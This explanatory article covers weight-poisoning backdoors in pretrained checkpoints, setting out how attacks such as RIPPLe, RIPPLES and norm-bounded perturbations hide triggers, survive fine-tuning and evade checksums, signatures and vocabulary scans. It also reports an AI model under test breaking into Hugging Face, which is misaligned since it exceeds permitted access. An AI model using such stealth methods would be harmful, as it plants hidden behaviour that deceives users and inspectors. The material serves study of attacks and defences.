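# Stealth constraints on weight-poisoned pretrained checkpoints

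## What a poisoned checkpoint has to hide, and from whom

Weight poisoning means planting a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model before other people download it. A model's weights are the millions to hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. The publisher distributes them in a file called a checkpoint. Whoever builds on a checkpoint inherits everything that training put into it, wanted or not, and nobody can see what that is by looking at the numbers.

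Most users download a checkpoint because they cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. The checkpoint has already learned general language from a huge amount of text, and they train it a little further on their own examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes some or all of the weights, usually only slightly. The user then deploys the result. The main place to find checkpoints is Hugging Face, a public hub. Düzgün (2026) scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories there in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Users often get a checkpoint through a middleman rather than directly from its original publisher. Hugging Face (2026) describes individuals and small collectives who adapt and redistribute other people's models or quantize them, which means storing each weight in fewer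 bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that a behaviour planted in a checkpoint can survive the user's fine-tuning. They describe an attacker who either pretends to host a mirror of well-known weights or offers weights supposedly tailored to a special field. An inspector can catch a fake mirror by comparing its file with the original, but there may be no clean version of the specialised model to compare against.

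An attacker can also tamper with a checkpoint during delivery, without compromising its publisher. Many companies' servers download the model each time they start, and Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, lists several risks in that process: a compromised storage bucket, a hub reference redirected to a different version, and interception on the network. Attackers can also target the hub itself. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), an AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company said it had no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Notes by Lex's *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident July 21 2026* (2026).

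Poisoned weights differ from malware, although both can reach users through the same channels. Microsoft's February 2026 research on backdoor detection distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights, which leaves no malicious code to find and a model that behaves normally under almost all conditions. Düzgün found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total, that used hidden malware or doctored chat templates (the text pattern that software wraps around each prompt) rather than poisoned weights. This is not evidence that poisoned weights are rare, because a scan for foreign bytes and suspicious templates would miss them.

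### The backdoor in numbers

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a pattern. Kurita and colleagues used rare letter pairs such as "cf" and "bb". A common word like "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, where somebody would notice, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor. In one of their examples, adding "cf" to a sentence about a lifeless film raised the model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

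Researchers score such an attack on clean accuracy, attack success rate and persistence. In an invented example, the poisoned model is tested on 1,000 ordinary reviews and 1,000 negative reviews with the trigger "cf" inserted. If it labels 917 of the ordinary reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 91.7%. If it labels 980 of the triggered reviews positive, as the attacker wants, its attack success rate (some papers say label flip rate or backdoor accuracy) is 98%. Persistence is the share of that success rate that remains after the user fine-tunes the model. If 735 of the triggered reviews still come out positive, persistence is 735 out of 980, or 75%.

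Even a clean model gets some negative reviews wrong, so its label flip rate on triggered reviews is not zero. In the sentiment test that Kurita and colleagues ran, the rate was 4.2%, so an attack that fine-tuning had wiped out completely would still appear to work about one time in 25. A small gap in clean accuracy is also inconclusive. If a clean model got 920 of 1,000 ordinary reviews right and the poisoned one got 917, chance alone could explain the difference, because it typically moves such a score by almost a percentage point. And a user who downloads a single checkpoint has no clean version to compare it with.

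### The attacker's problem

Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the weights of the published checkpoint and F(θ) for the weights after the user has fine-tuned it. Let T be a loss, a number that is low when the model puts triggered inputs in the class that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the θ that makes

T(F(θ))

as small as possible. The awkward part is F. The user runs the fine-tuning, on data and with settings that the attacker may not know, so the attacker has to plan for a process that somebody else controls.

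There is also a condition. If θ₀ stands for the honest weights and C for the loss on the user's own task, then C(F(θ)) has to come out about equal to C(F(θ₀)), because a user whose fine-tuned model is worse than expected may start asking why. (The RIPPLe attack, from the same paper, is an attempt to meet the aim and this condition together.)

Later attacks keep the same aim but add other kinds of constraints. Some require the poisoned weights θ to stay close to the clean weights θ₀, or to differ from them in only a few places. Others require the poisoned model to answer nearly as the clean one does on each ordinary input, a property called instance-wise consistency. This is much stricter than equal accuracy, because two models that each get 900 of 1,000 reviews right can disagree on 200 of them if they never make mistakes on the same review.

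Every added constraint leaves the attacker fewer weights to choose from. It can never lower the best attainable T, and it may leave a trigger that works less often or that fine-tuning removes more easily. Only experiments can show how much a constraint weakens the attack in practice.

### Measuring a change of weights

There are three common ways to measure how close a suspect checkpoint is to a reference. Suppose the reference model has four weights, (0.50, −1.20, 0.80, 2.00), and the suspect copy has (0.50, −1.17, 0.80, 1.96). The weight difference, suspect minus reference, is (0, 0.03, 0, −0.04).

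The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the weights that changed, here 2. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the difference, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest single change regardless of sign, here 0.04.

The same L2 norm can belong to very different changes:

| Weight difference | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
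|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.03, 0, −0.04) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0.05) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) | 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

A norm bound limits the change to the weights as measured by one norm, such as L0, L2 or L∞, so "a small change" is ambiguous unless the norm is named. An attacker who keeps L0 low concentrates the change in a few weights, which may stand out. Keeping L∞ low tends to spread small changes over many weights. The L2 norm of such a change also depends on the size of the model. In a model with 100 million weights, shifting every weight by 0.0001 gives an L∞ norm of 0.0001 but an L2 norm of 1, so L2 figures from models of different sizes are not directly comparable.

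### What the inspector holds

Whether any of this hides the backdoor depends on which of the following the person checking the file has. They may have more than one.

- The checkpoint and nothing else. They can search the weights for odd values, but they have to decide what is odd without knowing what the values used to be. They cannot compute a weight difference at all, so a tight norm bound protects the attacker here only indirectly, if it does.
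- A checksum or signature of the original. This settles whether the file in front of them is that original, byte for byte.
- The original weights, as a reference model. Now they can subtract, and norm bounds are the attacker's answer to them. Finding the right original may be the hard part. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 568,496 models with a base-model tag among 1,922,385 on Hugging Face, or 29.6%, and a tag is no proof of descent.
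- Several honest fine-tunes of the same original. From these they can learn how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights, and in which parts of the model. An L2 norm of 1 looks harmless if honest fine-tunes come out at 0.9 and alarming if they come out at 0.01.
- Permission to run the model. They can measure clean accuracy and try out phrases that they suspect of being triggers, although there are far too many phrases to try them all. If they can run the reference model alongside, they can compare the two answers input by input, and then equal average accuracy no longer shields the attacker.

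A company that sells access to a model over the internet lets customers send inputs and read outputs but keeps the weights to itself. Microsoft's backdoor scanner does not work in that setting because it needs the model files and a machine to run them on. It does not need a clean copy of the model.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum takes the least effort of the checks on that list, and no stealth constraint weakens it. The relevant kind is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same one. The size of the change therefore doesn't matter under any norm. A change to one weight in the ninth decimal place fails the comparison just as a wholesale replacement does, provided that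 the file stores the change. A fake mirror of a famous model cannot pass if the user has the true checksum and compares it.

The same strictness means a checksum can verify only exact copies. A benign fine-tune fails the check, and so does a benign file converted to another format. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each transformation of a model requires a new measurement and a new signature. A new model has no earlier checksum to match. The checksum's source also matters, because an attacker who controls the download page can post the poisoned file with its correct checksum.

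Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that for software in general, a recorded hash shows that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded it, but not that they were ever the right bytes. Nesbitt's answer is signing, in which the publisher signs the file's hash with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to Kliukovkin, a user who fixes the expected hash in advance will catch a changed file or a re-pointed reference, but a signature also protects a user when the attacker controls the storage location and every note beside the file, because the attacker still lacks the key.

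But "the right bytes" then means the bytes this publisher released. A publisher who has poisoned the model can still sign it, and the check will succeed. Google (2025) acknowledges in its post on model signing that the guarantee assumes the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The matching specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the files of a release, including settings and weights, with their hashes and puts one signature over the whole list. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chipmaker has used the format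 for all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's account identity. This would stop a stranger from posing as Meta, but not from uploading a poisoned model under their own name.

Few commits on Hugging Face were signed in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that about 1,240 of that year's 2.02 million commits (saved changes to a repository) carried a signature, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The study counted signatures on commits rather than the newer signatures on whole models, so it doesn't show how common signing is now.

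Kliukovkin reports real adoption of model signing among publishers by July 2026, but users still had to check signatures by hand when they downloaded a model. Computing time hardly justifies this, since hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1% to delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the entire release, and that a signature on the weights alone leaves templates and configuration files open to tampering.

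The widest gap is probably quantization. People who run models on their own machines typically run a quantized copy, which the original publisher's signature does not cover. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether an outsider could use recorded inputs to rebuild, byte for byte, the files in the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 repositories that qualified recorded enough information, partly because the format has no field for the build environment. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each block of weights, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on standard PC processors, so it looks possible to close the gap.

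Someone who quantizes a checkpoint can currently plant a backdoor in the smaller copy and sign it validly, and no signature ties that copy to the weights the original publisher signed. Repeating the quantization from the original weights and checking for an exact match would expose this tampering, but not a backdoor already in the original, because an honest quantization of a poisoned checkpoint would also match.

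## RIPPLe and normal task accuracy after fine-tuning

A user with no checksum to compare will still notice how well the model works after fine-tuning, so Kurita and colleagues designed their attack, RIPPLe, to preserve normal task accuracy. Earlier work on weight poisoning had focused mainly on finished models rather than checkpoints that someone else would fine-tune. Several later papers on attacking language models use RIPPLe as the baseline to outperform.

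The stealth condition set by Kurita and colleagues, C(F(θ)) ≈ C(F(θ₀)), requires the poisoned checkpoint to reach about the same task loss after fine-tuning as a clean one. To apply it, they tuned the attack on a poisoned version of IMDb, a collection of film reviews, and accepted only settings that lowered clean performance by at most two points. They then used those settings on other datasets, where the two-point limit was not guaranteed to hold, and some of the results were far worse.

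The condition constrains only average performance after fine-tuning, so it allows the published checkpoint to behave oddly before fine-tuning and its weights to differ from the original by any amount.

### Why the two kinds of training conflict

The simplest way to poison a checkpoint is to train it on data that includes examples containing the trigger and labeled with the attacker's chosen class. Kurita and colleagues use this method as their baseline and call it BadNet, after an earlier attack on image models. It does not account for the effects of the user's fine-tuning.

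A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast a loss rises as that weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The user's fine-tuning follows the gradient of the clean loss C and ignores the triggered loss T. To a first approximation, one step with learning rate η (the step size) changes T by −η ∇T·∇C, where ∇T·∇C is the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. In an invented model with two weights, let ∇T be (2, −1) and ∇C be (−1, 1). The inner product is −3, so a step with η = 0.01 raises T by about 0.03. The backdoor gets weaker although the user has never seen a trigger. RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, adds a penalty for this conflict, so that the attacker minimises

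T(θ) + λ max(0, −∇T(θ)·∇C(θ)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example the penalty is 3λ. It is zero whenever the inner product is zero or positive, so it discourages the gradients from opposing each other but does not require them to agree.

The formula describes only the first step of fine-tuning, and a real run takes thousands. An attacker who lacks the user's data also has to estimate C from a similar public dataset. So it was not obvious that the penalty would help much in practice.

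A variant called RIPPLES adds a step called "embedding surgery" before the poisoning starts. The attacker replaces the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with the average embedding of words typical of the desired class, such as "great" for positive reviews. RIPPLES then trains the rest of the model too, while other attacks change only the trigger's embedding.

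### What the user's test would show

Kurita and colleagues ran their main experiments on BERT, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), detect offensive posts (OffensEval) and filter spam (Enron emails). The attacker wanted the model to classify inputs containing triggers as positive, inoffensive or legitimate, respectively. The attack needed one trigger for an SST-2 sentence of about 11 words, three for an OffensEval post of about 32 words, and 30 for an Enron email chain of about 328 words.

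In some runs the attacker had the user's whole fine-tuning dataset, and in others only a proxy, such as IMDb in place of SST-2 or the Lingspam spam dataset in place of Enron.

| Task and attacker's data | Model | Attack success (%) | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | clean | 4.2 | 92.9 |
| SST-2, full data | BadNet | 100 | 91.5 |
| | RIPPLe | 100 | 93.1 |
| | RIPPLES | 100 | 92.3 |
| SST-2, IMDb as proxy | BadNet | 14.5 | 83.1 |
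| | RIPPLe | 99.8 | 92.7 |
| | RIPPLES | 100 | 92.2 |
| Enron | clean | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| Enron, full data | BadNet | 97.1 | 41.0 |
| | RIPPLe | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| | RIPPLES | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Enron, Lingspam as proxy | BadNet | 97.3 | 41.0 |
| | RIPPLe | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| | RIPPLES | 60.5 | 68.8 |

The clean score is accuracy for SST-2 and macro F1 for Enron. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the average F1 across classes, with a maximum of 100.

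When the attacker has the user's own SST-2 data, RIPPLe's penalty hardly affects normal accuracy. RIPPLe's lead of 0.2 points over the clean model amounts to two sentences in a test set of 872, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Even BadNet gets only about 12 more sentences wrong than the clean model, and few users would find that suspicious.

The penalty helps most when the attacker has only IMDb reviews as the proxy. BadNet then loses almost ten points of clean accuracy, which a user could well notice, and its trigger works on only 14.5% of inputs. RIPPLe stays within 0.2 points of the clean model, and its trigger almost always works. With Yelp or Amazon reviews as the proxy, BadNet also reaches 100% success and loses about two points of clean accuracy or less.

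On OffensEval, RIPPLES kept F1 within a point of the clean model's 80.2, and its attack succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of posts containing the trigger. RIPPLe without embedding surgery had attack success rates of 80.4% and 87.1% with proxy data.

Accuracy is most useful as a check in spam detection. BadNet has a 97% success rate but an F1 of only 41. A filter that lets every email through would also score about 41 if 70% of the test emails were legitimate, and it would "succeed" on all the triggered spam without needing a trigger. BadNet may have produced something close to that. RIPPLe with full data has an excellent clean score, but its success rate is no higher than the clean model's, so it passes the check because there is practically no backdoor to find. Only RIPPLES with full data combines a normal score with a working trigger, which succeeds a little more than half the time. Kurita and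 colleagues suggest that spam contains such obvious signs, like mentions of drugs and quick riches, that a few odd letters can't outweigh them.

With Lingspam as the proxy, even RIPPLES loses 30 points of F1. This happened even though Kurita and colleagues had retuned the penalty's strength for spam using held-out Enron emails, which an attacker with only a proxy wouldn't have. The stealth condition is easy to meet when the attacker can guess the user's data well, but may be impossible to meet otherwise.

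### A higher learning rate

In all these results, the user fine-tunes BERT with a learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002) and batches of 32. Kurita and colleagues varied these settings for RIPPLES on SST-2, with full data. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% when they changed the training algorithm or added weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero. It was 99.7% with batches of 8. Raising the learning rate to 5e-5 cut it to 65.0%, or to 63.1% with batches of 8.

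The poisoned model's clean accuracy also fell, to 90.1 with the higher rate alone and 90.7 with both changes. But the clean model dropped too under the combined settings, from 92.9 to 90.9, so the loss comes mostly from the user's settings rather than the poison. The two models differ by only 0.2 points, so a user can't tell from normal accuracy whether fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor.

The methods also differ more in the combined settings than on SST-2 with full data, where their results were similar. BadNet's attack success rate fell to 39.5% and RIPPLe's to 50.5%, while embedding surgery alone gave 38.6%. With proxy data, RIPPLES kept a rate between 50.0% and 55.8%. RIPPLe's ranged from 29.6% down to 10.3%, which is not far above the clean model's 6.3%.

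To test whether the attacker had prepared for the wrong learning rate, Kurita and colleagues poisoned at 5e-5 too, but the attack success rate was still only 60.2%. They conclude that fine-tuning near the highest learning rate at which training still works can be an effective countermeasure.

That seems optimistic. On OffensEval, with the same change of settings, RIPPLES still had a success rate of 100% with full data and 81.7% and 91.3% with proxies. On XLNet, another language model, the change cut the success rate to 40.2%, but it also lowered the clean model's accuracy from 93.9% to 85.4%, a large loss for a precaution against poisoning that probably isn't there. The change wasn't possible for spam, because training broke down at learning rates above 2e-5.

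In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) raised the fine-tuning learning rate to 1e-4, five times the original. Without embedding surgery, RIPPLe's backdoor then succeeded on 18.0% of triggered SST-2 inputs, compared with 8.9% for a clean model. They traced this weakness to the backdoor's location in BERT's upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most.

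Their own attack also poisons the lower layers. It kept 56.5% at the same learning rate, with a clean accuracy of 89.5 against 92.5 for the clean model. That three-point loss is larger than Kurita and colleagues allowed, so on this task the attack persisted better but reduced accuracy more noticeably.

### Trying every word

Clean accuracy doesn't measure how a model behaves on inputs that contain the trigger, so Kurita and colleagues propose a different test. They insert one word from the vocabulary into a sample of texts and record how often the label flips to the suspected target class. They repeat this for every word, then plot each word's flip rate against its frequency in a large body of ordinary text (they used a corpus of books).

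Some words flip labels legitimately because of their meaning. For example, adding "excellent" to a lukewarm review should make it more positive. Such words tend to be fairly common, while triggers are usually rare, so a very rare word with a very high flip rate is suspicious. In the SST-2 and OffensEval models, all five triggers had distinctly higher flip rates than the other rare words.

The stealth condition doesn't help the attacker evade the scan, because it limits the clean loss C, while the scan measures the flip rate on triggered inputs, which the attacker is trying to raise. With a single-word trigger, the obvious way to avoid detection is to make the trigger flip fewer inputs. This is roughly what happened with the Enron model, where the attack was weaker and the triggers stood out less clearly.

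The test takes little compute. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 entries, so trying each in 100 short sentences takes about three million runs of the model, which a single graphics card can finish in well under a day. The test doesn't require the original weights or knowledge of the trigger, but it does require a model that already assigns labels, so a user would normally run it after fine-tuning.

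A scan that inserts only one copy of each word into long texts could miss a trigger that works when the attacker repeats it. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) counted how many copies of a RIPPLES trigger it took to change a label. One was enough on SST-2, but IMDb reviews, which average 299 words, needed about four. A scan of word pieces may also miss names that a scan of whole words would catch, because BERT splits unusual names into several pieces. Kurita and colleagues used five company names as triggers, including Nvidia and Airbnb, and got 100% success with 92% clean accuracy.

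Kurita and colleagues expected triggers of several words to defeat the scan, and Li and colleagues confirmed this a year later by training a model to respond to two rare words together and ignore either one alone. Neither word stood out in a scan of the words in SST-2. BERT's vocabulary yields some 930 million ordered pairs, and a scan for paired triggers would have to test each in many sentences. However, the paired trigger lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 to about 88%, against 92.5% for a clean model, and an ordinary accuracy check might well catch that drop. On Lingspam, the trigger succeeded on 91.2% of messages, with a clean F1 of 99.2, close to the clean model's 99.5.

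Some newer triggers aren't words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes a language model leak its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. After fine-tuning on news classification, the poisoned model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so RIPPLe's stealth condition holds almost exactly. The attack still worked about 40% of the time, and scanning the vocabulary for trigger words would not detect it.

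Scanning the whole vocabulary is still useful where single words matter. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to LoRAs, small add-on files of weight changes, for image generators. It measures how strongly the add-on changes the model's internal response to each vocabulary entry, rather than counting flipped labels. Part of a trigger ranked first in 89.4% of 840 poisoned add-ons and in the top five in 99.4%. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, excluding the time to load the model. The method also works on some longer triggers, because a single fragment often sets off the backdoor on its own. It wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless add-ons, and it needs the base model and a set of harmless add-ons for comparison.

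### Attacks that do not need to know the task

RIPPLe's biggest practical weakness is that the attacker must guess what the user will do with the checkpoint. Shen and colleagues removed the need to guess by tying the trigger to a fixed internal output of the model instead of a label. Whatever task the user adds, triggered inputs share that output and so tend to get the same label, though the attacker can't know in advance which one. Their triggers needed about 1.5 insertions on IMDb, against four for RIPPLES. They also report nine for RIPPLES on Enron, but that comparison is unfair to RIPPLES because they had poisoned those models for film reviews and then tested them on spam.

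*Patronus* (2025) reports results for NeuBA, another attack of this type, on nine tasks. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the clean model's on every task. Attack success ranged from 11% on IMDb to 88% on a test of offensive language, while clean models mislabeled 9% and 31% of triggered inputs on those two tasks. A user could not have told from the clean accuracy scores which of the nine models had a working backdoor.

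A backdoor built for one task can also cause strange behaviour in others. In *The Ripple Effect* (unrelated to RIPPLe), Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) poisoned BERT to classify film reviews containing "Trump" as negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 91.57%, about a point below normal. When they reused the checkpoint to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, it put 99.88% of the entries containing the trigger under "Animal". Because "Trump" is a common name, somebody would probably notice these errors. An inspector who doesn't know the attacker's task might therefore be able to run the vocabulary scan on another task and look for words that push everything into one class. Zhang and colleagues trained only the newly added classifier and left the rest of the model fixed, so the effect may be weaker when a user fine-tunes all the weights. They also found that an attacker can reduce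 the effect by training on other tasks while poisoning the model.

### The gradient idea in newer models

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, revisited the conflict between gradients in more recent language models. They went further than RIPPLe by looking for triggers whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of the clean task. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, an ordinary trigger scored 0.20, and its success fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. An optimised trigger scored 0.60 and stayed at 100%. Two triggers are too few to establish how much alignment an attacker needs, but the result fits Kurita and colleagues' explanation. In the two larger models that Cui, Han and colleagues tested, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, clean fine-tuning cut the ordinary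 trigger's success to 4% and zero.

Cui and colleagues say that their attack preserves clean accuracy, and in most of their tests it roughly does. But when they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on film reviews and then on mathematics and programming, the poisoned version solved 41.0% of the mathematics problems and scored 87.8% on reviews, compared with 58.9% and 93.6% for the clean version. A user with a clean model for comparison would almost certainly notice the gap. It almost disappeared when they reversed the order of the tasks, so whether accuracy reveals this backdoor seems to depend partly on the user's training schedule. A detector that examines the model's internal activity while it runs did better, catching 99% of triggered inputs, though it also flagged 10% of harmless ones.

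### Hiding the backdoor before fine-tuning

RIPPLe requires normal task accuracy only after fine-tuning, so an inspector can test the checkpoint before then. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on image models, notes that backdoors built to survive fine-tuning often leave the published checkpoint visibly compromised. Newer attacks try to avoid this early detection with backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model.

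*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of them, FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor). The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning while preparing the checkpoint and keeps its outputs close to those of the original model. Testing the checkpoint for the bad behaviour before fine-tuning would therefore find little. Testing the fine-tuned model is more promising, since the backdoor should be active by then. FAB's published tests cover only models with up to 3 billion weights, and its success drops sharply when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour.

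## Weight changes kept inside a norm bound

RIPPLe sets no limit on how far the poisoned weights may move, so an inspector who has the original model can subtract its weights from the poisoned ones and may find large differences. Garg, Goel, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors*, asked whether an attacker can plant a backdoor while keeping every weight within a small distance ε of its original value, which bounds the L∞ norm of the weight difference by ε.

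The idea comes from adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misclassify them. Garg and colleagues limit changes to a model's weights in a similar way. Their attacker downloads a finished model, alters it slightly and puts it back online, either by setting up a fake website or by breaking into the server that hosts the original. They also argue that quantization could help hide the changes, because rounding the weights alters them slightly too.

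### The loss and the projection

Let M be the original model, M′ the attacker's copy and t the class that the attacker wants. For an input x, the attacker minimises

ℓ(M′(x), t) if x contains the trigger, and
λ ℓ(M′(x), M(x)) if it does not.

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the intended answer, and λ sets how much agreement with the original counts. The second line compares the copy's answer with the original model's answer rather than the correct one, so a copy that fixed one of the original's mistakes would incur a penalty. In principle this encourages instance-wise consistency, although Garg and colleagues report only average accuracy.

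A projection after each training step keeps the weights close to their original values, since the loss itself does not. Suppose three weights start at (0.50, −1.20, 0.80) and ε is 0.01. The first may then range from 0.49 to 0.51, the second from −1.21 to −1.19 and the third from 0.79 to 0.81. If a training step takes them to (0.523, −1.204, 0.788), the projection returns (0.510, −1.204, 0.790). It moves the first and third weights to the nearest edge of their ranges and leaves the second unchanged because it is still within its range. The next training step starts from these projected values, so it can adjust weights that still have room to compensate for those at their limits.

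### What a tight bound does to accuracy

Garg and colleagues tested the method on a word-LSTM, a small text classifier that reads film reviews word by word and labels them positive or negative. The trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a review, and the attacker wanted a positive label.

| Bound ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | L2 norm of the change (% of the original weights' norm) |
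|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 80.78 | | |
| 0.001 | 81.05 | 53.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.005 | 76.32 | 78.06 | 1.42 |
| 0.01 | 77.60 | 99.15 | 2.34 |
| 0.1 | 79.78 | 100 | 3.64 |
| none | 80.36 | 100 | 3.99 |

Garg and colleagues measured the attack success rate by adding the trigger to every test review, including those that were already positive, so a model with no backdoor would score around 50%. The attack therefore failed at the tightest bound, where the rate was 53.75%. If half the reviews are positive and stay positive, the 78.06% in the next row means that the trigger flipped only about 56% of the negative ones.

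Clean accuracy falls by more than four points at ε = 0.005 and then recovers as the bound loosens. Garg and colleagues suggest that learning the trigger interferes with clean accuracy when the bound is tight. At ε = 0.001 the model can hardly change, so it keeps its accuracy and learns no backdoor. At 0.005 it can learn part of the backdoor, but only through changes that also make it less accurate on ordinary reviews. At 0.1 the weights can change enough for the model to learn the backdoor and stay accurate.

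This is a reasonable hypothesis because the copy is identical to the original when the attack begins, so the agreement term is near its minimum and the trigger drives nearly all of the initial weight changes. Results from a second classifier, a word-CNN, also fit the hypothesis. With ε fixed at 0.01, raising λ brought clean accuracy back towards the original's and lowered attack success.

The word-CNN lost more accuracy on the same reviews, falling from 79.96% to 72.76% at ε = 0.005, and its backdoor was weaker there. But on a dataset that separates subjective from objective sentences, both classifiers had a trigger that worked at least 97.9% of the time at ε = 0.01, and both were slightly more accurate than before the attack, so an inspector who looked only for lost accuracy would have no reason to suspect either one. Garg and colleagues think the extra training, which included additional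 copies of some examples, may have contributed to the gain.

The last two columns of the table suggest that the bound achieves less than one might expect, because the LSTM's weights moved by only 3.99% in L2 norm without it. Setting ε to 0.01 reduced this to 2.34% and lowered clean accuracy by another 2.8 points. The bound had much more effect on the largest single change, which fell from about 0.16 to 0.01. It therefore helps the attacker mainly against an inspector who looks for large changes in individual weights.

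Image models gave similar results. Garg and colleagues attacked three ResNet networks that sort small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), using a black square in the lower right corner as the trigger. With ε at 0.005, the attack lowered the accuracy of the deepest network, ResNet-56, from 93.27% to 91.95%, and the trigger worked on 99.92% of images. That drop is about 130 more mistakes in 10,000 test images, too many to attribute to chance if the inspector can also test the original network.

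The attack was easier on deeper networks. At ε = 0.002, the trigger worked on 18% of images in the 20-layer network, 37% in the 32-layer network and 75% in the 56-layer network, compared with 10% for random guessing. This is probably because a deeper network has more weights, so the attacker can combine more tiny changes. If so, a value of ε that prevents a backdoor in a small model may not prevent one in a large model.

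Garg and colleagues did not fine-tune any of these models after the attack, so their results show that a backdoor fits inside a tight bound but not that it would survive further training. They also gave the attacker the original model's training data, which few attackers would have.

### Why a backdoored model lies close to the clean one

The LSTM is not the only model whose weights change little when poisoned without a norm bound. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary poisoned training almost always ends near the clean model if it starts there, and they offer a mathematical explanation.

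Suppose the clean weights θ₀ are at a minimum of the clean loss C, so the gradient of C is zero. Poisoned training minimises C + rT instead, where T is the loss on triggered inputs and r is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Let the new minimum be at θ₀ + δ, where the gradients of the two parts cancel. For a small δ, the gradient of C at that point is about Hδ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. If g is the gradient of T at the clean weights, then Hδ + rg ≈ 0, and so

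δ ≈ −r H⁻¹ g.

The weight change is minus the poisoning ratio times the inverse Hessian times the poison gradient. Because the inverse Hessian divides by the curvature, the weights move most in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat.

In an example with two weights, r = 0.1, g = (−4, −4), and the clean loss has a second derivative of 50 in the first weight and 2 in the second. The first weight then moves by 0.1 × 4/50 = 0.008 and the second by 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.2. The triggered loss falls by about 4 × 0.208 = 0.83, while the clean loss rises by ½(50 × 0.008² + 2 × 0.2²), or about 0.04. The fall is twenty times the rise, and in this approximation that ratio is always 2/r, whatever the curvature.

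Zhang and colleagues also derive how long δ has to be. If the attack works once the triggered loss has fallen by an amount D, a change of length about

D / (‖g‖ cos φ)

is enough, where ‖g‖ is the length of the poison gradient and φ is the angle between g and H⁻¹g. The distance is short when the trigger has a strong effect on the loss and acts mainly on weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. Rare words and blank corners of images meet the second condition. In a simple classifier with one weight per word, for example, the clean loss does not depend at all on the weight of a word that never occurs in clean text. This gives another reason for the rare letter pairs that Kurita and colleagues chose as triggers, and Garg's black square sits in a corner of the image.

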